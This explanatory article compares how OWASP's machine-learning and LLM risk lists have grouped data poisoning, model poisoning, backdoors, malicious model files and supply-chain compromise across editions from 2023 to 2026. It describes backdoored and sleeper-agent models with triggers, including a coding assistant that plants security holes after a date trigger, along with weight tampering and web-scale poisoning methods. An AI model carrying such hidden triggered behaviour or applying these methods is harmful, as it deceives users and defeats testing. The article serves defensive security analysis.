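# How OWASP's AI risk lists have grouped data poisoning, model poisoning and supply-chain compromise since 2023

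## What are the OWASP lists, and what do poisoning, backdoor and supply-chain compromise mean?

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on building secure software. Volunteers do almost all of the work. Its publications include the "Top 10" lists, which rank security risks and give a description, example attacks and countermeasures for each. OWASP has long kept such lists for ordinary software, and in 2023 its volunteers began two more for artificial intelligence. The OWASP Machine Learning Security Top 10 (the ML list) covers all kinds of machine learning, from spam filters to face recognition. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (the LLM list) covers software built on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

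Both lists cover attacks that corrupt a model, but they group those attacks differently, and the grouping has also changed between editions. The ML list spreads them over several entries. The LLM list started with an entry on "Training Data Poisoning", which OWASP widened in November 2024 to "Data and Model Poisoning". Supply-chain risk, which comes from using a model or dataset obtained from someone else, had its own entry in version 1.0 and still has one in the edition of August 2026. The two entries overlap, since a poisoned model downloaded from a stranger fits both.

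### What a Top 10 is for

A Top 10 list is meant to raise awareness and set priorities. In the letter that opens the 2025 edition, OWASP (2024) called the 2023 list "a big success in raising awareness". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP designs these lists to help developers, data scientists and security professionals decide what to deal with first.

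For the 2023 list, contributors brainstormed for a month, wrote up 43 distinct threats and voted in several rounds to choose ten, according to version 1.1 (OWASP, 2023). Nearly 500 experts took part, more than 125 of them actively. The list shows what a large group of practitioners found most pressing at the time, but it is not a full classification of attacks. Because its length is fixed at ten, a new entry can displace an older one. The early rankings also did not measure how often each attack happened. The 2026 edition is the first for which the project weighed the contributors' ranking against a large body of incident data, according to a supporter quoted in the press release (OWASP, 2026).

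A Top 10 does not certify anything either. It has no pass mark, and OWASP offers the 2025 edition "for general informational purposes only". Each entry in the ML list has a chart that rates exploitability, detectability and impact (3, 2 and 4 for data poisoning), but OWASP warns in version 0.3 of that list that the chart is only a sample based on one scenario, and that the real risk depends on the particular system.

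The two lists are also written for somewhat different readers. OWASP wrote version 1.1 of the LLM list mainly for people who design and build applications and plug-ins on top of LLMs. On its page for the 2026 edition, OWASP (2026) also names software architects and chief information security officers. The ML list is for developers and security experts too, but also for the engineers and operations staff who build and run machine-learning systems. Many people belong to both audiences, but the typical reader of each has different access to training data. Someone who trains a spam filter usually holds the training data and can inspect it. Someone who builds on an LLM often depends on a model that another organisation trained, and may never see the data behind it. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* treats this dependence as normal.

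The lists also differ in status. Version 0.3 of the ML list is a draft, and a copy of its code repository is labelled "OWASP Incubator", meaning the project is at an early stage. The GenAI Security Project, which publishes the LLM list, has had flagship status at OWASP since March 2025. The ML list is still in use, though. The AI governance framework of FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, cites the list's entries by their 2023 numbers in FINOS's *OWASP ML Security Top 10*.

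### The terms

A trained model consists largely of numbers called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers by running the model over data, and they are then stored in a file. An attacker can target the data, the weights or the file.

*Data poisoning* means altering the data a model learns from so that the trained model misbehaves. For example, a spammer can poison a filter's training data by getting his own messages into it, labelled as legitimate mail. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* lists three stages at which an attacker can poison an LLM's data: pre-training, when the model learns from general text; fine-tuning, when developers train it further for a particular task; and embedding, when text is converted into numerical vectors.

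*Direct weight tampering* means changing a model's parameters without going through its training data. In the PoisonGPT case, which OWASP cites in its supply-chain entry, someone directly altered a model's parameters to make it spread misinformation, then published it on Hugging Face, a public hub for sharing models. The ML list uses "model poisoning" in this narrow sense, where the attacker manipulates the model's parameters (according to the Japanese translation, *ML10:2023 モデルポイズニング (Model Poisoning)*). OWASP uses the phrase more loosely elsewhere. LLM04:2025 includes it in its title but does not define it separately.

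A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a customer-service model might follow every rule until a message contains a certain nonsense word, and then skip the identity check. A *sleeper agent* is a model that behaves normally until a trigger or condition sets off hidden behaviour. A coding assistant, for instance, might write sound code until the prompt mentions a date after a certain year, and from then on leave security holes. The terms mean nearly the same thing, but "backdoor" refers to the behaviour and "sleeper agent" to the model that has it. OWASP points out in LLM04:2025 that both are hard to test for, because the model may behave exactly as it should until the trigger appears.

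*Supply-chain compromise* is harm that enters through a model, dataset, adapter, package or service obtained from someone else. (An adapter is a small set of extra weights, often made with a method called LoRA, that changes how a base model behaves.) In one case that OWASP mentions, attackers used the public registry of Python packages to trick model developers into downloading a compromised component of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. This attack did not require poisoning a model. OWASP's supply-chain entry covers much more than poisoning, including outdated components, unclear licences and changes to a supplier's privacy policy.

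A *malicious model file* runs an attacker's code when someone loads it. Attackers usually use pickle, a Python format for saving objects, because loading a pickle file can execute instructions stored inside it. A data scientist who opens such a file may give an attacker control of her computer before the model produces any output. "Poisoning" describes this attack badly because the model's weights can be unaltered. OWASP nonetheless mentions it in LLM04:2025 as one of the "risks beyond data poisoning" that come with shared models.

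### Three questions, and one attack with three labels

The six terms answer three separate questions about an attack:

- What did the attacker alter? The answer may be the data (data poisoning), the weights (direct weight tampering) or the file (a malicious model file).
- Through whom did the alteration come? It may have happened in the organisation's own pipeline, or it may have arrived from a supplier, in which case it is a supply-chain compromise.
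- What results? The model's output may get worse in general, it may become biased, or the model may carry a backdoor and so be a sleeper agent. A malicious model file has a different kind of result, since its target is the computer rather than the model's answers.

The questions are separate, so a single attack can have an answer to each. In an example from OWASP's supply-chain entry, an attacker takes a popular open model and fine-tunes it to remove key safety features and perform well in insurance. The altered model scores highly on safety benchmarks but has narrowly targeted triggers. The attacker then puts it on Hugging Face and waits for people who trust the benchmark scores to download it. Suppose an insurance company downloads the model and builds a claims assistant on it.

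The model's weights changed through fine-tuning on data that the attacker had chosen for the purpose. This is data poisoning under OWASP's definition in LLM04:2025, which covers manipulating fine-tuning data to introduce backdoors. The fit is slightly awkward, since nobody broke into anyone else's dataset. If the attacker had edited the parameters by hand, the right label would be direct weight tampering. The insurance company would have had a hard time telling the two apart, because models are what OWASP calls "binary black boxes", and inspecting the file offers little assurance about what is in the weights.

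The model came from a stranger's account on a public hub, so this is a supply-chain compromise. The model also has a backdoor, because it works as advertised until a trigger appears. Poisoning, supply-chain compromise and backdoor are therefore all correct labels. A fourth would apply if the attacker had also hidden code in the file that would run on loading.

One answer can change without changing the others. An employee who plants the same trigger in the insurance company's own fine-tuning data commits data poisoning and creates a backdoor, but no supplier is involved. The compromised PyTorch component, by contrast, came from outside and could do its damage without changing any model's weights. The labels help an investigator decide whether to examine the training records, the supplier, or the model's behaviour under test.

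A catalogue can be organised entirely, or almost entirely, around one of these questions. The AI Exchange, a separate and longer OWASP guide, sorts threats by attack surface (how and where an attack takes place) rather than by impact. Its chapter *Development-time threats* treats the engineering environment and the supply chain as two such surfaces, which is close to asking through whom an attack came. Model theft still appears in three parts of the Exchange, as OWASP notes, because an attacker can steal a model in more than one way.

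### The editions, with names and ranks

Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's LLM list project, recounts in O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* that in the spring of 2023 he gave ChatGPT examples from OWASP's list for web applications and asked it to draft a Top 10 for LLMs in a similar format. He sent the result to Jeff Williams, one of OWASP's founders. Two public drafts followed, which Trend Micro dates to May and 1 July 2023. An early draft ranked training data poisoning tenth, according to ReversingLabs' *OWASP readies Top 10 for LLM app sec risk*. OWASP (2023) had moved it to third by draft 0.9, and it stayed there in the first full release.

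The table gives the relevant entries from version 1.0 onwards, along with those from the ML list. The number in each code is the entry's rank.

| Edition | Date | Poisoning entries | Supply-chain entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML list, draft 0.3 | 2023 | ML02 Data Poisoning Attack; ML07 Transfer Learning Attack; ML08 Model Skewing; ML10 Model Poisoning | ML06 AI Supply Chain Attacks |
| LLM list, version 1.0 | 1 August 2023 | LLM03 Training Data Poisoning | LLM05 Supply Chain Vulnerabilities |
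| LLM list, version 1.1 | 16 October 2023 | LLM03 Training Data Poisoning | LLM05 Supply Chain Vulnerabilities |
| LLM list, 2025 edition | 18 November 2024 | LLM04 Data and Model Poisoning | LLM03 Supply Chain |
| LLM list, 2026 edition | 3 August 2026 | LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | LLM04 Supply Chain |

The LLM dates up to 2024 come from the revision history in OWASP's 2025 edition, and the 2026 date comes from OWASP's download page. That page mentions updated rankings but doesn't list them, so the 2026 ranks rest on outside reports. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the full order, ReversingLabs puts supply chain and poisoning in the same two places, and security vendor Invicti's post *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* gives matching codes. OWASP's press release has less detail but is consistent with these reports, quoting a supporter who ranks Excessive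 Agency, the risk of giving an LLM too much freedom to act, third. Its move to third pushed supply chain and poisoning down one place each.

The supply-chain entry overtook the poisoning entry in 2025 and has stayed one rank above it, but neither has absorbed the other in any edition. Their titles help explain why they keep sharing cases. "Data and Model Poisoning" describes what the attacker altered and "Supply Chain" describes whom it came through, so a poisoned model from a supplier fits both. The entries already overlapped in 2023, when OWASP's supply-chain entry, *LLM05*, described third-party models and training data as open to tampering and poisoning. On its slides for version 1.1, OWASP (2023) also put "Supply Chain Verification" first among the ways to prevent training data poisoning. In the 2025 edition, OWASP acknowledged the overlap with a note in the supply-chain entry that some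 of the same risks also come up under LLM04.

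## How did the Machine Learning Security Top 10 divide these attacks?

Five of the ten entries in draft 0.3 of OWASP's ML list cover ways of corrupting a model. The other five mostly concern attacks that leave the model unchanged. An attacker may feed it a misleading input (ML01), extract information from it (ML03 and ML04), steal it (ML05) or alter its answers after it produces them (ML09).

The table lists the five relevant entries in draft 0.3. The last column gives OWASP's sample ratings for exploitability, detectability and technical impact, in that order.

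| Entry | What the attacker does | Example | Main advice | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML02 Data Poisoning Attack | Manipulates the training data | Adds falsely labelled spam to a spam filter's training data | Check data and labels, control access to them, test the model on separate data | 3 / 2 / 4 |
| ML06 AI Supply Chain Attacks | Modifies or replaces a library or model that a system uses, or the data that goes with a model | Uploads an altered copy of a common package to a public registry | Verify signatures, use vetted repositories, review package code | 5 / 5 / 4 |
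| ML07 Transfer Learning Attack | Trains a model on one task, then fine-tunes it on another to make it misbehave | Gets a manipulated face-recognition model into a security firm's system | Use trusted datasets, isolate models, run regular audits | 5 / 1 / 5 |
| ML08 Model Skewing | Manipulates the distribution of the training data | Sends fake feedback to a lender's credit model | Authenticate and clean feedback, compare predictions with outcomes | 5 / 2 / 5 |
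| ML10 Model Poisoning | Manipulates the model's parameters | Makes a bank's cheque reader take a 5 for a 2 | Regularise training, use robust architectures, protect the weights with cryptography | 5 / 3 / 3 |

OWASP defines ML02 as an attack that alters the data and ML10 as one that alters the model's parameters. ML06 is about where a component came from, and ML07 is about reusing models. Developers often take a model trained for one task and adapt it to another, which is called transfer learning, and what the model learned the first time can carry over. OWASP defines ML07 as an attack in which the attacker does the fine-tuning, but its advice is about keeping "malicious knowledge" in the attacker's model from reaching the target's.

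ML08 concerns the distribution of the training data, or the mix of cases in it. An attacker could in principle skew that mix without adding false records, for example by flooding a credit model's training data with genuine cases of one kind of borrower. The five entries therefore describe different aspects of an attack, so one attack can fit several of them.

### Examples that cross the lines

OWASP's example of model poisoning (ML10) overlaps with data poisoning (ML02). In the example, a bank uses a model to recognise handwritten characters so that it can clear cheques automatically. An attacker makes the model read a 5 as a 2, then introduces forged cheques that the model processes as valid. According to OWASP, the attacker can do this by modifying the model's parameters directly or by altering images in the training dataset. ML02 covers the second method. ML10 could reasonably include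 it too, because training data affects a model only through its parameters, so any successful data poisoning changes them. But then ML10 would include all of ML02, and there would be little point in having both.

The advice under ML10 also mixes defences against poisoned training data with defences against edits to the finished model. Regularisation adds a penalty during training, usually on large weights, so that the model depends less on quirks of its data. It might reduce the effect of some poisoned examples, but it can't stop someone from editing the finished file. Cryptographic protection, such as a hash (a short fingerprint of a file) recorded straight after training, will reveal a later edit to the weights. It won't reveal poisoned training data, because the hash is taken after the model has learned from that data.

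The face-recognition example for ML07 fits three entries. An attacker trains a model on manipulated images of faces and transfers what it has learned to a system that a security firm uses to verify identities. The system then misidentifies people, which lets the attacker in. Training on manipulated images is data poisoning, at least in a loose sense, since the dataset is the attacker's own. The firm also ends up running the attacker's model, which fits ML06 because that entry covers replacing a model that a system uses. OWASP doesn't explain how the transfer happens. An investigator would start with the supplier if the firm downloaded the model, or with the access logs if someone broke in and swapped it.

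Oddly, most of the advice under ML07 concerns datasets rather than models. OWASP recommends trusted training datasets and differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one record can influence a trained model. It doesn't recommend checking where a pre-trained model came from, although it lists insecure storage and sharing of such models among the weaknesses that make the attack possible.

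ML06 has a similar gap. Its definition covers models and data as well as libraries, but the example and nearly all the advice in draft 0.3 are about software packages, so there is little on checking a downloaded model for poisoning. In the example, the attacker alters a Python library such as NumPy or Scikit-learn and uploads the altered version to PyPI, the public Python package registry. Once the victim installs it, the attacker's code can steal information, change results or make the model fail, all without altering the training data or the weights.

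### Data poisoning and model skewing

ML02 and ML08 are the hardest pair to tell apart because both involve manipulated training data. In the example for ML08, a lender uses a model to predict applicants' creditworthiness. An attacker sends the system fake feedback indicating that the lender had previously approved high-risk applicants. The system adds this feedback to its training data, which raises the attacker's chances of getting a loan. (OWASP writes that the predictions are then skewed "towards low-risk applicants", presumably meaning that the model takes risky applicants for safe ones.) Because false training data has changed the model's behavior, the attack also fits ML02's definition of data poisoning.

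The overlap runs in the other direction too. OWASP's second example for ML02 is a model that sorts network traffic into categories such as email, web browsing and video streaming. The attacker adds many mislabeled examples, which changes the distribution of the training data as well as its accuracy. OWASP's recommendations for ML02 include watching for sudden changes in the data distribution.

A change in distribution is therefore a poor test for telling ML02 and ML08 apart, and OWASP's advice on each seems a better guide. The advice under ML02 is mainly about stored data and the people who label it. OWASP recommends encryption, access controls, more than one labeller, and keeping training data separate from production data. Much of the advice under ML08 is about the feedback loop, in which a system already in use turns the results of its decisions into new training data. Such a system can't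 keep training and production data fully separate, so it needs other defences, such as digital signatures on the feedback.

In the spam filter example, OWASP mentions that an attacker might hack into the data storage or bribe the labellers, and both of these belong under ML02. If the spammer instead opened several hundred email accounts and pressed "not spam" on his own messages, that would be model skewing on this reading, even if the bad records looked the same in the end. The investigator would need the log of who submitted feedback rather than the log of who opened the database. This distinction is an interpretation of the advice and doesn't appear in the definitions themselves.

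ML08 also covers more than attacks. OWASP lists biased data and incorrect sampling among the possible causes, so a skewed model may result from an honest mistake. This fits the project's stated scope, which includes situations without an attacker.

The definition of membership inference (ML04) also overlaps with data poisoning, apparently by mistake. It describes an attacker manipulating the training data so that the model exposes sensitive information, which, taken literally, makes ML04 a form of data poisoning. But membership inference normally means working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. OWASP's own example fits that usual meaning, since the attacker uses a model to find out whether someone's financial record was in a dataset.

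### What the ratings are worth

The ratings are not much help in choosing between entries. A high exploitability score means that the attack is easy to carry out, and a low detectability score means that it is hard to notice. The meaning of the impact score is less clear. OWASP explains the 5 for ML07 by the "high level of technical expertise" that the attack requires, and explains the 5 for ML08 in much the same way. These two scores seem to measure difficulty rather than harm. If so, they conflict with the exploitability scores for the same two entries, which are both 5, meaning "easy".

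Some of the other scores also seem inconsistent with the text. ML06 has the list's highest detectability score, yet OWASP warns in the example that a compromised package can go unnoticed for a long time. ML10 has the same scores as ML09, the entry on tampering with a model's output, although editing weights and intercepting answers are very different tasks. That may be a coincidence, but OWASP does not explain either set of scores.

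The scores also don't explain the ranking. Data poisoning ranks second, though it has the lowest exploitability score of the ten entries. Transfer learning attacks rank seventh, with top scores for exploitability and impact and the lowest score for detectability. Because OWASP itself urges caution about these charts, a security team would do better to rate its own system than to use OWASP's figures.

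OWASP does at least justify ML07's detectability score convincingly, by pointing out that a compromised model's results may appear correct and match expectations.

### Backdoors without an entry

That description would suit a backdoor, but neither "backdoor" nor "trigger" appears in draft 0.3. The closest example is the face-recognition system, where the attacker might present a manipulated image of himself and be accepted as a legitimate user. If the system recognised everyone else correctly, the manipulated image would be acting as a trigger. In the example, however, the system makes incorrect predictions more generally, and OWASP doesn't describe behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input triggers it. The cheque reader is even less like a backdoor. A model that reads every 5 as a 2 makes a specific mistake, but it does so for all customers, so the bank would soon find out.

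The list has no entry dedicated to backdoors, so a reader would have to consult at least four entries to find the ways an attacker could plant one. The attacker could put trigger examples in the training data (ML02), edit the weights (ML10), or offer a model that already has the backdoor to someone who will adapt it (ML07) or install it as is (ML06). ML07 probably comes closest to covering backdoors, and OWASP later cited it among the related frameworks for LLM04:2025.

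The missing category also affects the advice. Under ML02, OWASP recommends validating the model on data that wasn't used in training. This can reveal that a spam filter has become worse overall, but it would probably miss a backdoor, since a clean validation set is unlikely to contain the trigger. OWASP also suggests training several models on different subsets of the data and combining their predictions, so that an attacker has to compromise more than one. That could weaken a backdoor if the poisoned examples reached only some of the subsets.

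### How the titles changed

Some of the awkward fit between definitions and examples seems to come from renaming. In August 2023, Security Boulevard's *Reviewing the OWASP Machine Learning Top 10 Risks* listed ML01 as "Adversarial Attack", ML06 as "Corrupted Packages" and ML10 as "Neural Net Reprogramming". In draft 0.3 these became "Input Manipulation Attack", "AI Supply Chain Attacks" and "Model Poisoning". Astra Security, a vendor whose chief technology officer contributed to the list, gives both the old and new names for ML06.

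Some of the text in draft 0.3 still reflects the old titles. In the cheque example, OWASP still describes the model as "being reprogrammed" to identify characters differently. Under ML06, OWASP advises educating developers about supply-chain attacks and the importance of verifying packages before installation. The entry supposedly covers models and datasets but has little on either, because OWASP had widened the title and definition while the example and most of the advice still fit an entry on corrupted packages.

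ML06 then changed again. It is now "ML Supply Chain Attacks", a title that FINOS also uses, and an unofficial Japanese translation, OWASP's *ML06:2023 ML サプライチェーン攻撃 (ML Supply Chain Attacks)*, has a much fuller text. The supply chain in this version includes model hubs, data management platforms and the MLOps software with which engineers test, deploy and manage models. OWASP kept the altered package as an example and added two more:

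- An organisation leaves an inference platform, the software that runs its models, open to the internet. An attacker finds a web interface that requires no login and gains access to models that the organisation never meant to publish.
- An attacker impersonates an organisation's account on a public model hub and uploads a malicious model. An employee of the victim downloads it, and malicious code runs inside the victim's environment.

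The model-hub case adds malicious model files, which draft 0.3 had not described, to the ML list. The inference-platform case fits the supply-chain category less well. The attacker gains access to a private model without anyone tampering with a component, which is close to model theft (ML05). The only link to the supply chain is that the platform's software came from somewhere else.

The new advice fits the platform example better than the model-hub one. OWASP recommends restricting internet access to web interfaces, monitoring traffic and following the vendor's deployment instructions. The rest is about packages, as before, and OWASP still gives no specific advice on checking a downloaded model before loading it. The sample ratings changed from 5 / 5 / 4 to 4 / 5 / 5, so OWASP now rates the attack as slightly harder to carry out but greater in impact.

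The other relevant entries changed little or not at all. The translated *ML10:2023 モデルポイズニング (Model Poisoning)* has the same definition, advice and scores as draft 0.3. *ML02:2023 データポイズニング攻撃 (Data Poisoning Attack)* also has the same network-traffic example.

### Is the list still alive?

OWASP has neither finished nor retired the list. OWASP (2023) described the Top 10 as a draft on the project's wiki, which co-lead Shain Singh edited on 24 August 2023. In May 2024, Rallapalli (2024) still used draft 0.3 in *A Practical Approach to OWASP Machine Learning Security Top 10*, for a talk that demonstrated each vulnerability in a sample application. In July 2026, OWASP's own page still described the current version as a draft that was "being modified frequently". That notice is weak evidence of activity, since the same words appear in draft 0.3.

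There are better signs that work continued after that draft. ML06 has its new text, and the project has changed leaders. Draft 0.3 had three lead authors, Rob van der Veer, Singh and Sagar Bhure. OWASP's later list of leaders, *リーダー*, has Ben Kereopa-Yorke in place of van der Veer. In *Episode 28* of her AI security podcast, Farlow interviewed Singh about the project and directed listeners to a page on how to contribute.

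On this evidence, "dormant" is too strong a word for the list, but "being modified frequently" is also hard to believe. Draft 0.3 is the latest version with an identifiable number. The latest substantive change, the rewriting of ML06, came after that draft, but its exact date is unclear. Anyone who cites an ML entry should give the title and draft along with the code, because the same code, "ML06:2023", has been used for corrupted packages, AI supply-chain attacks and ML supply-chain attacks.

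## How did the 2023 LLM lists treat poisoned data and poisoned models?

The 2023 LLM lists had an entry for poisoned data but none for poisoned models, whereas the ML list had a separate entry on Model Poisoning. Training Data Poisoning (LLM03) covered the data a model learns from, and Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (LLM05) covered finished models that someone had tampered with and passed on. OWASP adopted this split in the second of three drafts and kept it in versions 1.0 and 1.1.

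### Three drafts

Steve Wilson worked alone on draft 0.1 over a single weekend, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*. CSO Online's report on the draft described all ten entries, with training data poisoning last and no entry for the supply chain. Most of the other entries covered problems that arise while an application is running, such as prompt injection (crafted input that makes an LLM do what an attacker wants), leaked data and careless error messages. The closest advice on supply chains was a recommendation, in the poisoning entry, to get training data from trusted sources.

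The first LLM list defined poisoning fairly broadly. According to CSO Online, the definition covered tampering with either the training data or the fine-tuning, which could introduce a security weakness, a bias or a backdoor. The LLM list therefore included backdoors from the start, whereas the word does not appear in draft 0.3 of the ML list.

OWASP (2023) later called this draft a "straw man" and kept only half of its entries in draft 0.5, dated 1 July. Training data poisoning remained and was already third, while Supply Chain was new at number five. OWASP explained in that draft that supply-chain vulnerabilities had traditionally involved software components, but that AI developers also reuse pre-trained models and crowdsourced data.

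The poisoning entry became narrower in draft 0.5. Its description no longer mentioned fine-tuning or backdoors. Instead, OWASP listed some sources of LLM training text, including the Common Crawl archive of web pages and the books that made up 16% of GPT-3's training data. Backdoors now appeared only under Supply Chain, in two scenarios. In one, an attacker "poisons or tampers" with a copy of a public model such as LLaMA to create "a backdoor or trojan horse". In the other, the attacker does the same to a public dataset, so that models trained on it acquire the backdoor.

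Hurried editing seems a more likely explanation than a decision to move backdoors elsewhere. The reference list under LLM03 still numbered the entry LLM10, as in draft 0.1, and one piece of advice pointed readers to Inadequate Sandboxing, an entry that no longer existed.

OWASP had a team of at least 12 experts examine each entry for draft 0.9, the release candidate. The definition of poisoning from draft 0.1 returned almost word for word, but now the person manipulating the data could be "an attacker or unaware client of the LLM", which meant poisoning could be accidental. The supply-chain entry also grew to cover a "poisoned or tampered pre-built model" that a developer picks up for further training, as well as tampering by a hosting company or an outsourcing supplier.

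Draft 0.9 also had the first cross-reference between the two entries. In the supply-chain entry, OWASP recommended testing supplied models and data for tampering and poisoning, "as discussed in LLM02 Training Data Poisoning". The number was wrong, since LLM02 was Insecure Output Handling.

### From version 1.0 to version 1.1

Version 1.0 revised the definition of training data poisoning. OWASP's slides defined it as "manipulating the data or fine-tuning process" and did not mention who does the manipulating. A third-party copy of the full entry, *LLM03*, also has a scenario that was not in draft 0.9. If an application uses its customers' input as training data, a malicious customer can enter false material as part of a prompt injection, and the model may later learn from it.

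Version 1.1 followed in October. Contributors had raised 35 suggestions, and OWASP "clarified the differences between related risk types", according to its *Announcing the LLM Top 10 version 1.1 Update* (2023). The table shows how the poisoning entry had changed by then.

| Version | What the attacker manipulates | Mentions backdoors? | Advice on the origin of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Training data or fine-tuning procedures | Yes | Use trusted sources |
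| 0.5 | Training data | No | Keep attestations, similar to an SBOM |
| 0.9 | Training data or fine-tuning procedures | Yes | Keep attestations, similar to an SBOM |
| 1.0 | The data or fine-tuning process | Yes | Keep attestations, similar to an SBOM |
| 1.1 | Pre-training data, or data used in fine-tuning or embedding | Yes | Keep attestations in an ML-BOM |

An SBOM, or software bill of materials, lists the components in a piece of software. An ML-BOM is the equivalent for machine learning and can list models and datasets.

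The new definition in version 1.1 is narrower in one respect, although it names three stages. Under version 1.0, an attacker could manipulate the data *or* the fine-tuning process, which arguably covered someone who altered the training code but left the data alone. In version 1.1, the attacker manipulates pre-training data or "data involved within the fine-tuning or embedding processes", which leaves less room for attacks on the model itself. The narrowing was probably unintentional, since the change reads like an attempt to be more specific about stages.

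OWASP also added a short explanation of each stage. The one for embedding describes turning text into vectors that "can be used to train a language model". It doesn't mention that many applications use embeddings to search a retrieval store, which holds documents that the application adds to the model's input at run time. Whether version 1.1 counts a false document planted in a company's retrieval store as training data poisoning depends on how literally one takes the word "training".

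Version 1.1 names two attacks that draft 0.9 did not mention, split-view poisoning and frontrunning poisoning. Both exploit the way developers collect text from the web. In split-view poisoning, the curator of a dataset publishes a list of web addresses, and an attacker later takes over some of them and changes their content. Anyone who then downloads the dataset gets different content from what the curator saw. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits a site such as Wikipedia shortly before someone takes a snapshot of it, so moderators have no time to undo the edit. OWASP links to diagrams of both attacks but does not explain them in the text.

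The promised clarification did not cover the difference between poisoning and supply-chain compromise. In version 1.1, OWASP explains in a paragraph how Insecure Output Handling differs from Overreliance. The entries for Training Data Poisoning (LLM03) and Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (LLM05) have no similar paragraph, though readers might want one.

### The two entries side by side

The next table compares the entries as they stood in version 1.1.

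| | LLM03:2023 Training Data Poisoning | LLM05:2023 Supply Chain Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Manipulating pre-training, fine-tuning or embedding data to introduce vulnerabilities, backdoors or biases | Weaknesses in the supply chain that affect training data, models or deployment platforms |
| Examples | Malicious documents aimed at the training data; false content injected directly into training; unverified data; a user's confidential data ending up in training | Outdated packages; a vulnerable pre-trained model used for fine-tuning; poisoned crowdsourced data; unclear terms and privacy policies |
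| Scenarios | Output that misleads users; toxic data from a malicious user; false documents from a competitor; prompt injection that reaches the training data | A vulnerable Python library; a fraudulent plug-in; a compromised package; a poisoned model on a marketplace; a poisoned public dataset; theft by a supplier's employee; a change of terms |
| Prevention | Verify data sources, keep an ML-BOM, filter data, restrict what the model can collect, test for poisoning | Vet suppliers, keep an SBOM, scan and patch, sign models and code, test for tampering and poisoning |
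| References include | PoisonGPT; Microsoft's chatbot Tay; backdoor attacks on language models | PoisonGPT; the compromised PyTorch package; BadNets, a paper on backdoors in the model supply chain |

Poisoned datasets fall under both LLM03 and LLM05. A crowdsourced dataset that an attacker has seeded with false records fully meets the definition of LLM03, and it is also one of OWASP's examples under LLM05. The only difference is that LLM05 covers only data from outside sources, and that difference is small because OWASP says under LLM03 that external data sources carry the higher risk.

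LLM03's definition mentions backdoors, but none of its examples or scenarios describes one. Both backdoor scenarios are under LLM05. In the first, an attacker poisons a pre-trained model that specialises in economic analysis and social research, creating a "back door" that generates misinformation. In the second, a poisoned dataset leads to a back door that "subtly favors certain companies in different markets". OWASP doesn't mention a trigger in either case. Favouring certain companies is a bias, and calling it a backdoor is a loose use of the term unless the bias appears only in response to particular inputs.

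The most concrete poisoning attacks in LLM03 are in its advice on prevention. OWASP suggests testing with AutoPoison, a research tool whose attacks can make a model promote a brand name in its answers or refuse requests. The entry's attack scenarios are vaguer. The first has no attacker and warns only that an LLM's output can mislead people and lead to biased opinions or "even worse, hate crimes".

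### Tampered models

A tampered pre-trained model belonged under LLM05, as it had since draft 0.5. In version 1.1, the LLM03 entry comes close to the subject only in its advice to check model cards (developers' descriptions of their models) and in its reference list, which includes PoisonGPT, a case of direct weight tampering. The LLM05 reference list also includes PoisonGPT.

Neither entry has a name for direct weight tampering. They do not use the phrase "model poisoning" or mention weights or parameters. In the drafts, an attacker "poisons or tampers" a model, but in the corresponding scenario of version 1.1, the attacker only "poisons" it. A reader cannot tell whether the attacker fine-tuned the model on bad data or edited its weights directly.

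For someone downloading a model this may not matter much. The advice under LLM05 is to vet the supplier, check the signature and test the model, and it would be the same for either method. (A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the file since the publisher signed it. It is no protection if the publisher is the attacker.)

It matters more when the tampering happens in-house. Suppose a bank employee with server access edits the weights of a model that the bank fine-tuned itself. He hasn't touched the training data, so the definition of LLM03 doesn't fit. No supplier is involved, so LLM05, the supply-chain entry, doesn't really fit either. The most useful advice is nonetheless under LLM05, where OWASP tells organisations that use their own model to keep it in a secure repository that tracks data, models and experiments.

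### Advice that appears twice

In both entries of version 1.1, OWASP recommends anomaly detection, adversarial robustness (making a model resistant to deliberately harmful data, or testing whether it is) and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Under a third entry, Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM06), OWASP recommends checking input "to prevent the model from being poisoned".

The repetition is partly justified, because the two entries assume different access. LLM03 includes measures that only the people training a model can take, such as watching the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are, for signs of poisoning. The tests under LLM05 are for models and data that a supplier has already delivered. OWASP warns there that such tests are "emerging techniques" and may be easier to carry out as part of a red-team exercise, but LLM03 recommends much the same techniques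 without that warning.

The two entries are harder to reconcile on provenance records. In LLM03, OWASP recommends keeping an ML-BOM and links to CycloneDX 1.5, its own standard for such inventories. In LLM05, it says that "at the time of writing, SBOMs do not cover models, their artifacts, and datasets", and suggests secure repositories instead. These statements don't strictly contradict each other, since an ML-BOM is not an ordinary SBOM. But someone who read only the supply-chain entry, LLM05, would conclude that no inventory for models existed, even though OWASP recommended one in LLM03. The LLM05 references do include a news story about the US Army considering "AI BOMs". John Sotiropoulos, a member of the project's core group, raised the same proposal with Infosecurity Magazine as a way to make AI companies more transparent.

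Better cross-references might have prevented this. In version 1.1, LLM05 still refers readers to Training Data Poisoning, now by name and without the wrong number, but the link leads to the version 1.0 text, which doesn't mention an ML-BOM. LLM03 tells readers to "verify the supply chain of the training data" but doesn't refer them to LLM05, the supply-chain entry.

### What the project leads said about scope

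Wilson told Infosecurity Magazine that the document was for software developers, particularly those working out how to build LLMs into their own applications. Much of LLM03 suits these readers badly. The entry recommends verifying a model's pre-training data, but these developers often build on someone else's model and can't check what it was trained on. OWASP partly addressed this in version 1.1 by noting that attacks on developers most commonly involve the data they use for fine-tuning and embedding, which they may well control.

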